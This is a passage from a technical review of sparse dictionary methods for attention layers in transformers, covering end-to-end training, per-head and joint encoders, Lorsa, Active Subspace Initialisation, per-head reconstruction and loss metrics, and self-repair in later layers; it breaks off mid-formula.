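In end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues splice the dictionary into the frozen model at every training step and adjust it to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi \sum_i f_i,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the original and the spliced predictions and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation.

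Their main experiments are on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, just before layer 6. Each dictionary starts with 46,080 features and trains on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They picked three dictionaries with similar loss increases for close study:

| Trained to match | L0 | Live features | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
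| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same increase in loss, the dictionary trained on predictions needs only 40% as many active features as the ordinary one. At equal L0, between 50 and 300 active features, both kinds of end-to-end dictionary raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary kind. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results.

End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training because every step has to run the rest of the model. Braun and colleagues therefore checked whether ordinary training would catch up with more resources. Neither enlarging the dictionary to 76,800 features nor doubling the training text noticeably improved its results.

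Part of the saving seems to come from features that ordinary training divides too finely. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was on average 0.166 higher in an ordinary dictionary than in the one trained only on predictions. Clusters of nearly parallel features help reconstruct small variations in the activation that may hardly affect the predictions. The ordinary dictionary also faithfully reproduced a direction of low importance for the model's behaviour, while the dictionary trained on predictions and later activations did not.

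The main objection is that the spliced model may reach the right predictions by a different route. For example, a dictionary could learn to exploit a transformation in a later layer that the original model never uses, or uses for something else. Frozen weights do not prevent this, because the later layers will process whatever vector they receive. The larger errors in later activations, mentioned earlier, suggest that something of the kind happened. Braun and colleagues respond by adding a term that compares those activations directly:

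$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the residual stream at layer $k$ in the original model, $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the stream after splicing at layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new term. A dictionary trained this way does about as well on loss at a given L0 as one trained only on predictions. The new term reduces the errors in later layers, but the dictionary still has a larger error at layer 6 than the ordinary one because the sum starts one layer later. The researchers acknowledge that the term may bring back features that matter little for the predictions.

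They also consider the worry that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They answer that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for that directly. This is a good argument for the training method, but it gives less support to using the loss increase as a score. For an end-to-end dictionary, the loss increase is no longer the independent check that Bricken and colleagues wanted, and a low value mostly confirms that training worked. Comparing later activations is a better check, but it also stops being independent when the added term trains the dictionary to match them.

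End-to-end training is attractive for attention layers because it prioritizes contributions by their effect on the model's output. In the earlier induction example, missing one head's contribution added one percentage point to the FVU but raised the loss by 0.0135 nats. Training on squared error would give that contribution little priority, while training on KL divergence would concentrate on the tokens where the head matters. If the added term also covered the residual stream immediately after the attention layer, it would include the squared error on $o$, so a dictionary could be trained on both squared error and KL divergence.

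The small size of the signal may make training difficult. Zeroing the head outputs of layer 13 in Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.0140 nats. If the resulting KL divergence is about as small, a dictionary that never activates a feature is already within about 0.014 nats of a perfect score. The sparsity penalty would have to be weak enough that activating features still lowers the total training loss. This problem doesn't arise in the residual stream, where destroying the activations ruins the predictions, so the 45% figure may not carry over to a single attention layer.

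### One dictionary for all heads or an encoder for each

The choice of encoder also affects which errors remain. If each head has its own dictionary and training loss, a head with small outputs no longer competes with the others for features.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* takes this approach for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. It otherwise largely follows the training set-up of Kissane and colleagues. The purpose is to explain each feature in terms of features that enter the layer, and for that a single head is much easier to work with. If $u$ is the encoder direction of a feature of head $h$, its coefficient at position $i$ is

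$$f(z^h_i) = \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; u \cdot W^h_V x_j\right),$$

leaving out the bias. There is only one attention weight for each pair of positions, so each term can become a rule of the form "this earlier, that now". One feature in the first layer, for instance, is active mainly when the text has "If" earlier and the current word is "then". A feature that spans twelve heads would need twelve sets of attention weights.

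About 100 such rules predict fairly well when most features are active, though the predictions are worse in later layers. But the rules describe the dictionary's features, and the analysis leaves out the part of the incoming activation that its dictionary fails to capture, so even perfect rules for every feature would leave each head's reconstruction error unexplained.

Separate dictionaries also make a layer's description longer. If each of twelve dictionaries uses 5 features per token, the layer uses 60, compared with 3 to 21 for Kissane and colleagues' joint dictionaries. A feature spread over two heads has to appear in both heads' dictionaries. If the number of active features per head is fixed, those assigned to a head that has nothing to contribute on a token cannot be reallocated to another head.

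The head-decomposed transcoder in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* avoids this last problem. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. This one reads the outputs of the separate heads and predicts $o$:

$$f = \operatorname{TopK}\big([W_1 z^1, \dots, W_H z^H] + c\big), \qquad \hat o = D f + b.$$

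Each encoder $W_h$ takes input only from its own head. TopK then keeps the 128 largest coefficients across all heads, so a head can have more of them on images where it contributes more. The training loss is the squared error on $o$.

The same study trained a joint encoder with equal numbers of total and active features, on the same data and with the same random seed. It compared them in the late layers of two versions of CLIP's image encoder:

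| Image encoder | FVU, joint encoder | FVU, separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.068–0.094 | 0.088–0.120 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.107–0.214 | 0.136–0.258 |

The joint encoder reconstructs better in every layer, as expected, since it could reproduce the separate encoders by setting its weights for the other heads to zero. The study reports a penalty of 17% to 23% for separate encoders, but it divides the difference by their larger FVU. Relative to the joint encoder, their error is about 21% to 29% higher, assuming the ends of the ranges belong to the same layers.

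In return, each feature in a per-head dictionary belongs to one head. In the joint dictionary, the most important head for a feature accounted for only 10% to 14% of it on average, not much more than the 6% to 8% expected from an even split. This mixing could mean that the features really do span many heads, or that the joint encoder picks up any correlation that lowers the error, and the comparison cannot show which.

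To find which heads respond to written text in an image, the study ranked heads by their features and compared the ranking with the effect of suppressing each head. Ranking heads by how similar the images that activate a feature are worked much better with separate encoders, which raised the rank correlation from 0.494 to 0.712 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.116 to 0.404 on ViT-H/14. A gradient-based ranking worked equally well with either dictionary, but a gradient method that used no dictionary outperformed it. The benefit of separate encoders therefore depends on how researchers use the features.

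Separate encoders do not remove all mixing either, because the decoder $D$ is unrestricted. If heads A and B tend to be active on the same images, a feature that reads only head A can lower the squared error by writing a vector that came from head B. Forcing each feature to write only through its own head's block of $W_O$ could prevent this, but would probably raise the FVU.

### Predicting the output from the layer's input

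While the other dictionaries start from $z$ or $o$, Lorsa starts from the residual-stream vectors $x_j$ that the attention layer receives. He and colleagues designed it to compute its output in three steps:

1. Each Lorsa head computes queries, keys and attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ in the usual way.
2. It reads a single number from each position, $w^h_v \cdot x_j$, and averages these numbers under the attention weights to get its strength at position $i$:
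$$s^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_j).$$
3. Lorsa keeps the $K$ heads with the largest strengths at that position, and each of them writes along its one direction $w^h_o$:
$$\hat o_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} s^h_i\, w^h_o.$$

The strengths $s^h_i$ act as an SAE's coefficients, and the directions $w^h_o$ act as its dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat o$ and $o$, so Lorsa weights errors the same way as an SAE trained on $o$.

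For each layer of Pythia-160M, Lorsa has about 6,000 heads, with 64 active on each token, compared with 12 heads in the original layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 32,000 heads per layer, with 128 active, compared with 32 in the original. Giving every Lorsa head its own queries and keys would take too much compute, so heads share them in groups. In Pythia-160M, each group has 64 heads, which leaves 96 different attention patterns per layer. Reconstructions became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer attention patterns than original heads.

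Without the sparsity limit, Lorsa could copy the layer exactly. Each original head in Pythia-160M reads and writes 64 dimensions, so 64 Lorsa heads with the same attention pattern can reproduce it. The layer's twelve heads can therefore be reproduced by 768 Lorsa heads, if all of them are active on every token and their activations can be positive or negative. Lorsa's reconstruction error comes from allowing only 64 active heads per token, and from any failure of training to reach the best solution within that limit.

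He and colleagues report that error for three ways of setting the queries and keys, without giving the model or layer:

| Queries and keys | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original layer, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original layer and kept fixed | 12.4% |

The starting point hardly affects the error, but keeping the original attention patterns raises it by about a tenth. The researchers conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original parameters do not contain. One possible reading is that a unit of behaviour is spread over two heads, so its true pattern is a blend of theirs and Lorsa needs a new pattern to represent it properly. Another is that Lorsa learns patterns that fit the output better under a sparsity limit but differ from those the original layer used to compute it. In that case the lower FVU would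 come from a less faithful account of how the layer works, much like the different route in end-to-end training.

At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, Lorsa had a larger error than TopK SAEs with the same number of parameters and active units. He and colleagues find this reasonable, because an SAE's input is the vector it has to reproduce. If the attention output contains the information that "board" comes next, an SAE only has to recognise it there. Lorsa has to find the earlier "board" in the text, give it the right attention weight and read the right value from it, and a mistake at any of these steps becomes reconstruction error. Matching the number of parameters also favours the SAE, which gets about twice as many units because an SAE feature has two weights for each dimension of the residual stream and a Lorsa head has four. A higher FVU for Lorsa is therefore weak evidence that it has found worse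 units. Lorsa also explains more than an SAE does, since its attention patterns show where the information came from.

The two methods' errors are correlated, as the previous section described, so the extra difficulty of Lorsa's task cannot explain all of its error. Both methods also have many units that never activate.

### Dead features and Active Subspace Initialisation

A dead feature takes up memory and computation without reducing the error. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features, 64 of them active per token, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between 55% and 76% of the features were dead at the attention outputs, compared with at most 8% in the residual stream. Doubling the number of features raised the range for attention outputs to 67–83%, while doubling the number of active features in the original dictionaries lowered it to 26–57%.

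Wang and colleagues link dead features to the low effective rank of attention outputs. A new SAE usually starts with random feature directions, which lie mostly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, so each feature responds only weakly to any activation. A few features respond more strongly early on, and training turns them towards the directions in which the activations do vary. The rest may never again be among the largest coefficients that TopK keeps. This is one plausible mechanism, but Wang and colleagues say that the cause remains unresolved.

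Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialisation (ASI), changes only the starting point. They collect activations, subtract the mean and compute the singular vectors. They take the leading ones, usually 768 out of 4,096, as the columns of a matrix $V$. Then they draw a random decoder matrix $W_D$, with one feature per row, and project every feature onto the space that these vectors span:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^\top, \qquad W_E = W_D^\top.$$

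The encoder $W_E$ starts as the transpose of the decoder. Training then proceeds as usual, and features can leave the subspace. Before the projection, a random direction has on average about 19% (768/4,096) of its squared length inside the subspace. Any number of dimensions from 256 to 2,048 worked. A random subspace gave worse results than ordinary initialisation, so the benefit comes from matching the activations and not just from using fewer dimensions.

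The table compares ASI with ordinary TopK training and with the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced to revive dead features. Each dictionary has 32,768 features and reconstructs attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Layer and L0 | Method | Dead features | Normalised squared error | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, 40 | TopK | 20,395 | 0.363 | 0.00965 |
| Layer 15, 40 | Auxiliary loss | 37 | 0.343 | 0.00880 |
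| Layer 15, 40 | ASI | 11 | 0.337 | 0.00870 |
| Layer 15, 70 | TopK | 8,855 | 0.293 | 0.00681 |
| Layer 15, 70 | Auxiliary loss | 115 | 0.291 | 0.00669 |
| Layer 15, 70 | ASI | 2 | 0.286 | 0.00666 |
| Layer 7, 50 | TopK | 25,836 | 0.329 | 0.00541 |
| Layer 7, 50 | Auxiliary loss | 98 | 0.298 | 0.00459 |
| Layer 7, 50 | ASI | 5,308 | 0.289 | 0.00443 |

Compared with ordinary training, ASI reduces the error by 7% and the loss increase by 10% at layer 15 with 40 active features. At layer 7 the reductions are 12% and 18%. With 70 active features, where fewer features die even without ASI, both reductions are between 2% and 3%.

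ASI's advantage over the auxiliary loss is smaller, especially in downstream loss. With 70 active features, the two methods' loss increases differ by 0.00003 nats, which is less than the variation between random seeds. Wang and colleagues also ran each method 15 times at layer 15 with 50 active features. ASI was better on both measures, far too consistently for chance to explain, but its downstream loss was only about 0.0001 nats lower than the auxiliary method's.

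The number of dead features is a poor guide to reconstruction quality. At layer 7, ASI leaves 5,308 features dead and the auxiliary loss leaves 98, yet ASI has lower error and a smaller loss increase. Many of the features that the auxiliary loss revives apparently contribute little. Dead features are not the main source of error at layer 15 either. With 40 active features, ASI revives 20,384 dead features there, but a third of the squared error remains.

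In a much larger dictionary, with a million features on the same layer, 87% of features are dead after ordinary training. ASI alone reduces this share but leaves more dead features than the auxiliary loss does. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining dead features partly to the optimiser. Adam, the standard method for updating a network's weights, keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight. If a feature has been inactive for a long time, this average is out of date and can cause a disproportionately large update that permanently disables the feature. The SparseAdam variant updates the averages and weights only for active features. Combined with ASI, it reduces the share of dead features to below 1% and gives the lowest reconstruction error of the methods tested at that size.

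Wang and colleagues found practically the same error with ASI (0.00334) as without it (0.00350) in the directions that contribute least to the activations. An initialisation that concentrates on 768 directions could in principle have increased this error. In a blind rating of 100 features, half from each kind of dictionary, they found no significant difference in how consistent the features' meanings were.

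ASI makes little difference in the residual stream, where few features die anyway. It also fails when training starts with many active features and gradually reduces their number, as with the Llama Scope dictionaries, because the features drift out of the subspace early on and lose the advantage of their starting point. For such schedules, the researchers recommend training in the reduced space until the number of active features has come down, then moving to the full space.

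They also adapted the method to Lorsa, at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They divided 32,768 Lorsa heads into as many groups as the layer has original heads, and started each group in the subspace that its original head reads from and writes to. The number of dead heads fell sharply, and the reconstruction error and loss increase fell too. Each group also started with its original head's queries and keys, so the subspace was not the only change. But copying the queries and keys lowered Lorsa's FVU by only 0.1 percentage points in He and colleagues' experiment, so most of the improvement probably comes from the subspace and the matched output directions.

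## Measuring error and loss head by head

A dictionary trained on a whole attention layer can score well and still fail completely on one of the heads. Suppose one head holds 1% of the variance of $z$ and the dictionary captures none of it, while the other heads together have an FVU of 3%. The layer's FVU is then

$$0.01 \times 100\% + 0.99 \times 3\% = 3.97\%.$$

If the dictionary had reconstructed the failed head as well as the others, the figure would have been 3%. A difference of one percentage point is too small to suggest a missing head, so the failure shows up only if one measures each head separately.

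### Reconstruction error for one head

For head $h$, one keeps only the coordinates of $z$ that belong to it:

$$\text{FVU}_h = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon^h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z^h - \bar z^h\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{FVU} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\text{FVU}_h,$$

where $w_h$ is the head's share of the layer's variance. The second formula splits the FVU by head in the same way that Delisle and Tan split it for the first principal component. $\text{FVU}_h$ can exceed 100%. In a joint dictionary, a feature that mainly describes one head can also put small spurious values into the slice of a quiet head, and these may be larger than anything the quiet head really does.

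The second version measures the same error after the head's own block of the output projection:

$$\text{FVU}^{O}_h = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W^h_O\,\varepsilon^h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|W^h_O\,(z^h - \bar z^h)\|_2^2}.$$

The two versions are equal if the block stretches every direction of the slice by the same factor. Otherwise, the second version gives more weight to the directions that the head writes strongly into the residual stream.

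A good reason to prefer the second version for judging what a head contributes is that the lengths inside $z$ are partly arbitrary. Doubling all of a head's value vectors and halving its block of $W_O$ leaves the model's computation unchanged, but gives the head four times as much variance in $z$. In the example above, the head's share would rise from 1% to 3.9% and the layer's FVU from 3.97% to 6.8%, although the dictionary still misses the same head and reconstructs the others equally well. Uniform scaling doesn't change either per-head figure, but stretching only some of the head's directions and undoing the change in $W^h_O$ would alter $\text{FVU}_h$ while leaving $\text{FVU}^O_h$ the same.

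The drawback is that the projected figures no longer average to the FVU of the attention output, because the heads write into the same residual stream, where their outputs and errors overlap. $\text{FVU}_h$ also remains useful for diagnosing training, since it shows which heads a dictionary trained on $z$ reconstructs poorly. Evaluators can compute both figures from activations they have already collected, so there is little reason not to record both.

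### Splicing one head at a time

The corresponding measurement of downstream loss is the single-head splice. The dictionary still encodes the complete $z$, but the evaluator copies only head $h$'s slice of $\hat z$ into the forward pass and leaves the other heads' slices as they were. The attention output then changes by $-W^h_O\,\varepsilon^h$. The loss increase and the loss recovered for the head are

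$$\Delta_h = \text{CE}(z^1, \dots, \hat z^h, \dots, z^H) - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad R_h = 1 - \frac{\Delta_h}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl},h} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The ablation in the denominator removes head $h$ alone. Using the ablation of the whole layer instead would make almost every head seem well reconstructed. For example, ablating a layer might raise the loss by 0.050 nats, while ablating one of its heads raises it by 0.004. If splicing in that head's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.003, the dictionary has recovered 25% of the head's effect on the loss. With the whole layer's ablation in the denominator, the figure would be 94%.

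Measuring a twelve-head layer takes twelve splicing runs, twelve ablation runs and one clean run. The effects are small, so these runs need a lot of text. Suppose splicing one head typically changes the loss on a token by 0.05 nats in either direction. Over 128,000 tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.00014 nats. If ablating the head raises the loss by 0.001 nats, the uncertainty in $R_h$ is 14 percentage points, before allowing for errors in the denominator. If ablating the head doesn't change the loss measurably, $R_h$ has no useful meaning.

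Measuring only on tokens where the head has an effect can give a clearer signal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, rank tokens by a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's output raises the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later head or MLP. They found that large direct effects are sparse, and they averaged over the top 2% of tokens for each head. Someone evaluating a dictionary could do the same, using the unmodified model to choose the tokens so that the dictionary's errors don't influence the choice. This selection works less well for heads that mainly supply information to later heads and have little direct effect anywhere. For those, it would be better to choose tokens by how much ablating the head changes the model's predictions.

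### Why the single-head losses do not add up

The sum of the twelve loss increases will generally differ from the loss increase of the full splice, because errors from different heads combine in the residual stream.

If two heads' errors each have length 1 after projection, their sum has squared length 4 when they point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The table gives squared lengths in the residual stream. The last column shows how much the squared error falls when one head's reconstruction is replaced with its original slice and the other's is kept.

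| Directions of the two errors | First head alone | Second head alone | Both heads | Fall from restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Perpendicular | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The single-head measurements are identical in all three rows. When the two heads' errors are opposite, restoring one head increases the loss, because its error was cancelling the other's.

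The later layers add their own sensitivities, but the structure stays the same. Cut the matrix $M$ from the KL approximation into blocks $M_{hg}$, one for each pair of heads. For small errors,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h} (\varepsilon^h)^\top M_{hh}\,\varepsilon^h \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h \ne g} (\varepsilon^h)^\top M_{hg}\,\varepsilon^g.$$

The first sum contains the self terms, and a single-head splice measures one of them. The second sum contains the cross terms, which appear only when at least two heads have errors at once.

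In *HEART*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for a different kind of error. They speed up video diffusion models by letting each head skip most of its attention, so the errors come from the omitted parts of the attention calculation rather than from a dictionary. They show that the heads' errors add exactly at the attention output and, when small, approximately at the model's output. The squared error of the model's output then contains self terms and cross terms.

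Zheng and colleagues ignore the cross terms when deciding how much each head may skip. They test one head at a time with all the others intact, at three settings and four points in the denoising process, and choose the settings that keep the sum of the single-head errors low. On the video model Wan2.1-1.3B, this kept the accelerated videos closer to the originals than using one setting for all heads (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.80, compared with 21.04), at almost the same speed. So single-head measurements can be good enough for deciding which heads tolerate errors. The result is weak evidence about the size of the cross terms, since settings chosen without them could work well even if the cross terms were large. The researchers describe the sum as a local approximation, not an exact breakdown of the joint error.

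Wu and colleagues avoid the cross terms in another way, with an upper bound:

$$\|W_O\,\varepsilon\|_2^2 \le H \sum_{h} \|W^h_O\|_2^2\,\|\varepsilon^h\|_2^2.$$

Here $\|W^h_O\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the block can stretch a vector. The factor $H$ allows for the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction. For the two unit errors in the table, the bound is at least 4, even in the row where they cancel. In a layer with twelve heads, the bound is at least twelve times the sum of the heads' individual projected errors.

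Cross terms may well be larger for a joint dictionary than for skipped attention. If the dictionary lacks a feature that two heads write together, both slices have an error on the same tokens. When the heads write that feature in similar directions of the residual stream, these errors consistently reinforce each other. If the errors were independent from token to token and had zero mean, their cross terms in the squared error of the attention output would average to zero.

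The last column of the table suggests a check on the quadratic approximation. After splicing the whole layer, one can restore each head in turn, leaving the others spliced, and record how far the loss falls. In the approximation, restoring head $h$ removes its self term and all the cross terms that involve it. The total of these falls over all heads includes every cross term twice, while the total of the loss increases from single-head splices includes none. The joint loss increase should therefore be the average of the two totals. In the top row, the totals are 2 and 6, and their average is 4. If the average is far from the measured joint increase, the errors are too large for the approximation.

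Adding up single-head loss increases badly underestimates the joint effect when heads are redundant. If two heads in the earlier two-token induction example each raise the correct token's logit by 4, losing either one leaves a logit difference of 4 and raises the loss by about 0.018 nats. Losing both makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69 nats, nineteen times the sum of the single-head increases. A dictionary that misses both heads would therefore seem nearly harmless in every single-head splice.

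### Compensation in later layers

In that example the second head did nothing new when the first one failed. But later parts of a model can also change what they do in response to damage, and this is called self-repair. It cannot happen between heads of the same layer, which all compute their outputs from the same input before any of them writes to the stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout. (Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it would have been an obvious explanation for such robustness.)

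Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single heads, on ordinary text. Write $u$ for the direction in the final residual stream that raises the logit of the right token, treating the final normalisation as fixed. The direct effect of head $h$ is then $\text{DE}_h = u \cdot W^h_O z^h$. They replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared the change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

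$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{DE}_h.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. Across a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, ablating many of the model's heads changed the logit less than their direct effects would predict. Other model families gave similar results, mostly for heads in later layers.

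The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. In Pythia-410M, the same head could get almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit after ablation. A fixed correction, such as assuming that later layers restore 70% of a head's lost effect, therefore cannot account for self-repair.

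Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, which isn't a response by any head. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, the factor falls to $S'$, and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\,\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{DE}_h.$$

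Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop. The researchers estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, but cancel less of it after the ablation.

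For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on 100% of tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and replacement by output from another text on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Zero-ablating a single head can therefore make it look useless, which is another reason to use the mean or output from another text as the baseline for $R_h$.

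Other heads also contribute to the repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies self-repair in GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model has to complete with the right one of two names. Ablating the three heads that normally copy that name to the output shifted several later heads towards the right answer. Two of them, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, explained 39% of the self-repair. These heads normally lower the score of a token that the model is already about to copy, so they have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. Some backup heads also compensated, but in a qualitatively different way.

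Compensation by later layers complicates $R_h$ for a dictionary because it affects both parts of the fraction, possibly by different amounts. Suppose that without compensation, ablating a head would raise the loss by 0.010 nats and splicing in its reconstruction would raise it by 0.003, a recovery of 70%. If later layers offset 60% of the increase in both cases, the increases fall to 0.004 and 0.0012 and the recovery is still 70%. If they respond only to the complete ablation, the increases are 0.004 and 0.003 and the recovery drops to 25%. The evidence on self-repair comes from ablations, and a splice disturbs the model much less, so it could cause less self-repair or none.

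Splicing changes the head's direct effect by $-u \cdot W^h_O\,\varepsilon^h$, which takes only a dot product to compute. An evaluator can check for compensation by subtracting this number from the actual change in the logit. The difference is how much the rest of the model added or took away. This comparison works best for heads in late layers. In an early layer, most of a head's influence may be indirect, and the difference then mixes compensation with ordinary downstream damage.

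### Which heads write a feature

Suppose that a head turns out to be badly reconstructed. The next thing to know is which of the dictionary's features describe that head at all. Kissane and colleagues have two methods for assigning features to heads. The first uses only the decoder. If $d_k^h$ is head $h$'s slice of feature $k$'s direction, the weight-based head attribution is

$$a_{k,h} = \frac{\|d_k^h\|_2}{\sum_{g=1}^{H} \|d_k^g\|_2}.$$

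A feature with slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads, and zeros elsewhere, is attributed 57% to the first head and 43% to the second. Because the formula adds lengths rather than squared lengths, many small slices can make a feature look more widely spread than it is. For example, if a unit-length feature has a slice of length 0.9 in one head and equal slices in the eleven others, the main head has 81% of the squared length but only 38% of the attribution.

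For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the highest attribution to it. The heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly had features for single words, word pairs and syntax. Features were more abstract in the middle layers and less abstract near the end. The estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles comes from this survey, so it depends on how well the dictionaries cover each head. If a dictionary missed a head's role, the survey would include only the features that happened to have nonzero slices for that head.

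The second method, direct feature attribution (DFA), uses the encoder and applies to one token at a time. It splits a feature's coefficient by head and by earlier position, like the split for dictionaries trained on $o$ in the previous section. Before the ReLU and leaving out biases,

$$w_k \cdot z_i = \sum_{h} w_k^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(w_k^h \cdot v_j^h\bigr).$$

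DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to a particular word.

The two methods can give different results, for example when a feature's encoder reads only from head A but its decoder also writes part of what head B usually contributes. DFA then attributes the feature to head A alone, while the decoder weights attribute it to both heads.

Kissane and colleagues call the slice length only a proxy for how strongly a head writes a feature. The length is measured before $W_O$, which can change the slices' relative lengths. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the first head's block shrinks its slice from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second head's block stretches its slice from 0.6 to 1.2. The head with the larger attribution then writes a vector only one sixth as long as the other's. Replacing $\|d_k^h\|_2$ by $\|W^h_O d_k^h\|_2$ corrects this. Even the corrected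 length doesn't establish that the head matters for the feature's effect on predictions. Later layers may not use the direction it writes, and the slice may exist only because the head's output varies with that of other heads that produce the effect. The feature may also be active so rarely or so weakly that its average effect is negligible.

Only an intervention can establish how much one head's part of a feature affects the loss. The evaluator subtracts $f_k\,d_k^h$ from that head's slice of the original $z$, leaves everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error, and records the change in loss on tokens where the feature is active. Repeating this for each head gives causal shares to compare with the attributions. The causal shares may not add up to the effect of deleting the whole feature, for the same reasons as with the single-head splices.

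### Whether the head is the right unit

All these measurements treat heads as the parts of an attention layer. If attention superposition is common, this division is convenient but not natural. He et al. collect several kinds of evidence for such superposition. Some heads do unrelated things, such as successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help form acronyms. People have failed to interpret the attention patterns of most heads. Dictionaries for attention outputs contain features that several heads contribute to. Other researchers have shown directly, in a small constructed model, how two heads can hold five units.

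He and colleagues add their own measure, the number of original heads that each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M draws on. They express the output of every original head as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs. For a given Lorsa head, the coefficients from the original heads sum to roughly one, so they can serve as shares. They average these shares over more than a million tokens, then find the smallest number of original heads whose shares total more than 90%.

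| Original heads needed to pass 90% | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

There is no clear trend across layers. The main text of the same paper gives a lower figure of about 25% for learned units that spread over multiple heads. This matches the detailed count only if it refers to units that need three or more heads.

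Under the 90% cut-off, a unit that draws 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as spread over two heads, although a single-head splice of the main head would reveal most of the damage to it. Other units are divided more evenly. One Lorsa head that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, both of which are induction heads themselves. Splicing either one alone leaves about half of the unit intact.

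As with joint encoders, some of the spread in the table could come from training rather than from the model. This is because combining two heads that usually act together helps Lorsa keep its error low with few active units.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support by decomposing the model's weights. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any input and still gives the same output when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded pieces to remove, wholly or in part. Activation dictionaries are not tested this way. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers typically spanned multiple heads. Bushnaq and colleagues could explain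 some of these pieces, such as a query piece and a key piece in one layer that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

The number of pieces that the method finds seems fairly stable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that it stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers allowed from half to four times as many pieces as in their main run. It also notes that the trained decomposition only partly meets the requirement that one can remove any combination of unneeded pieces. The method shares one bias with Lorsa. Training for few active pieces may favour those that span several heads, because a piece that spans twelve heads counts no more than a piece confined to one.

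Heads remain the easiest parts to measure, because everyone agrees on where one head ends and the next begins, whereas the units in a learned decomposition change with the method. A reasonable compromise is to splice groups of heads. For two heads $h$ and $g$, the quantity

$$I_{hg} = \Delta_{\{h,g\}} - \Delta_h - \Delta_g$$

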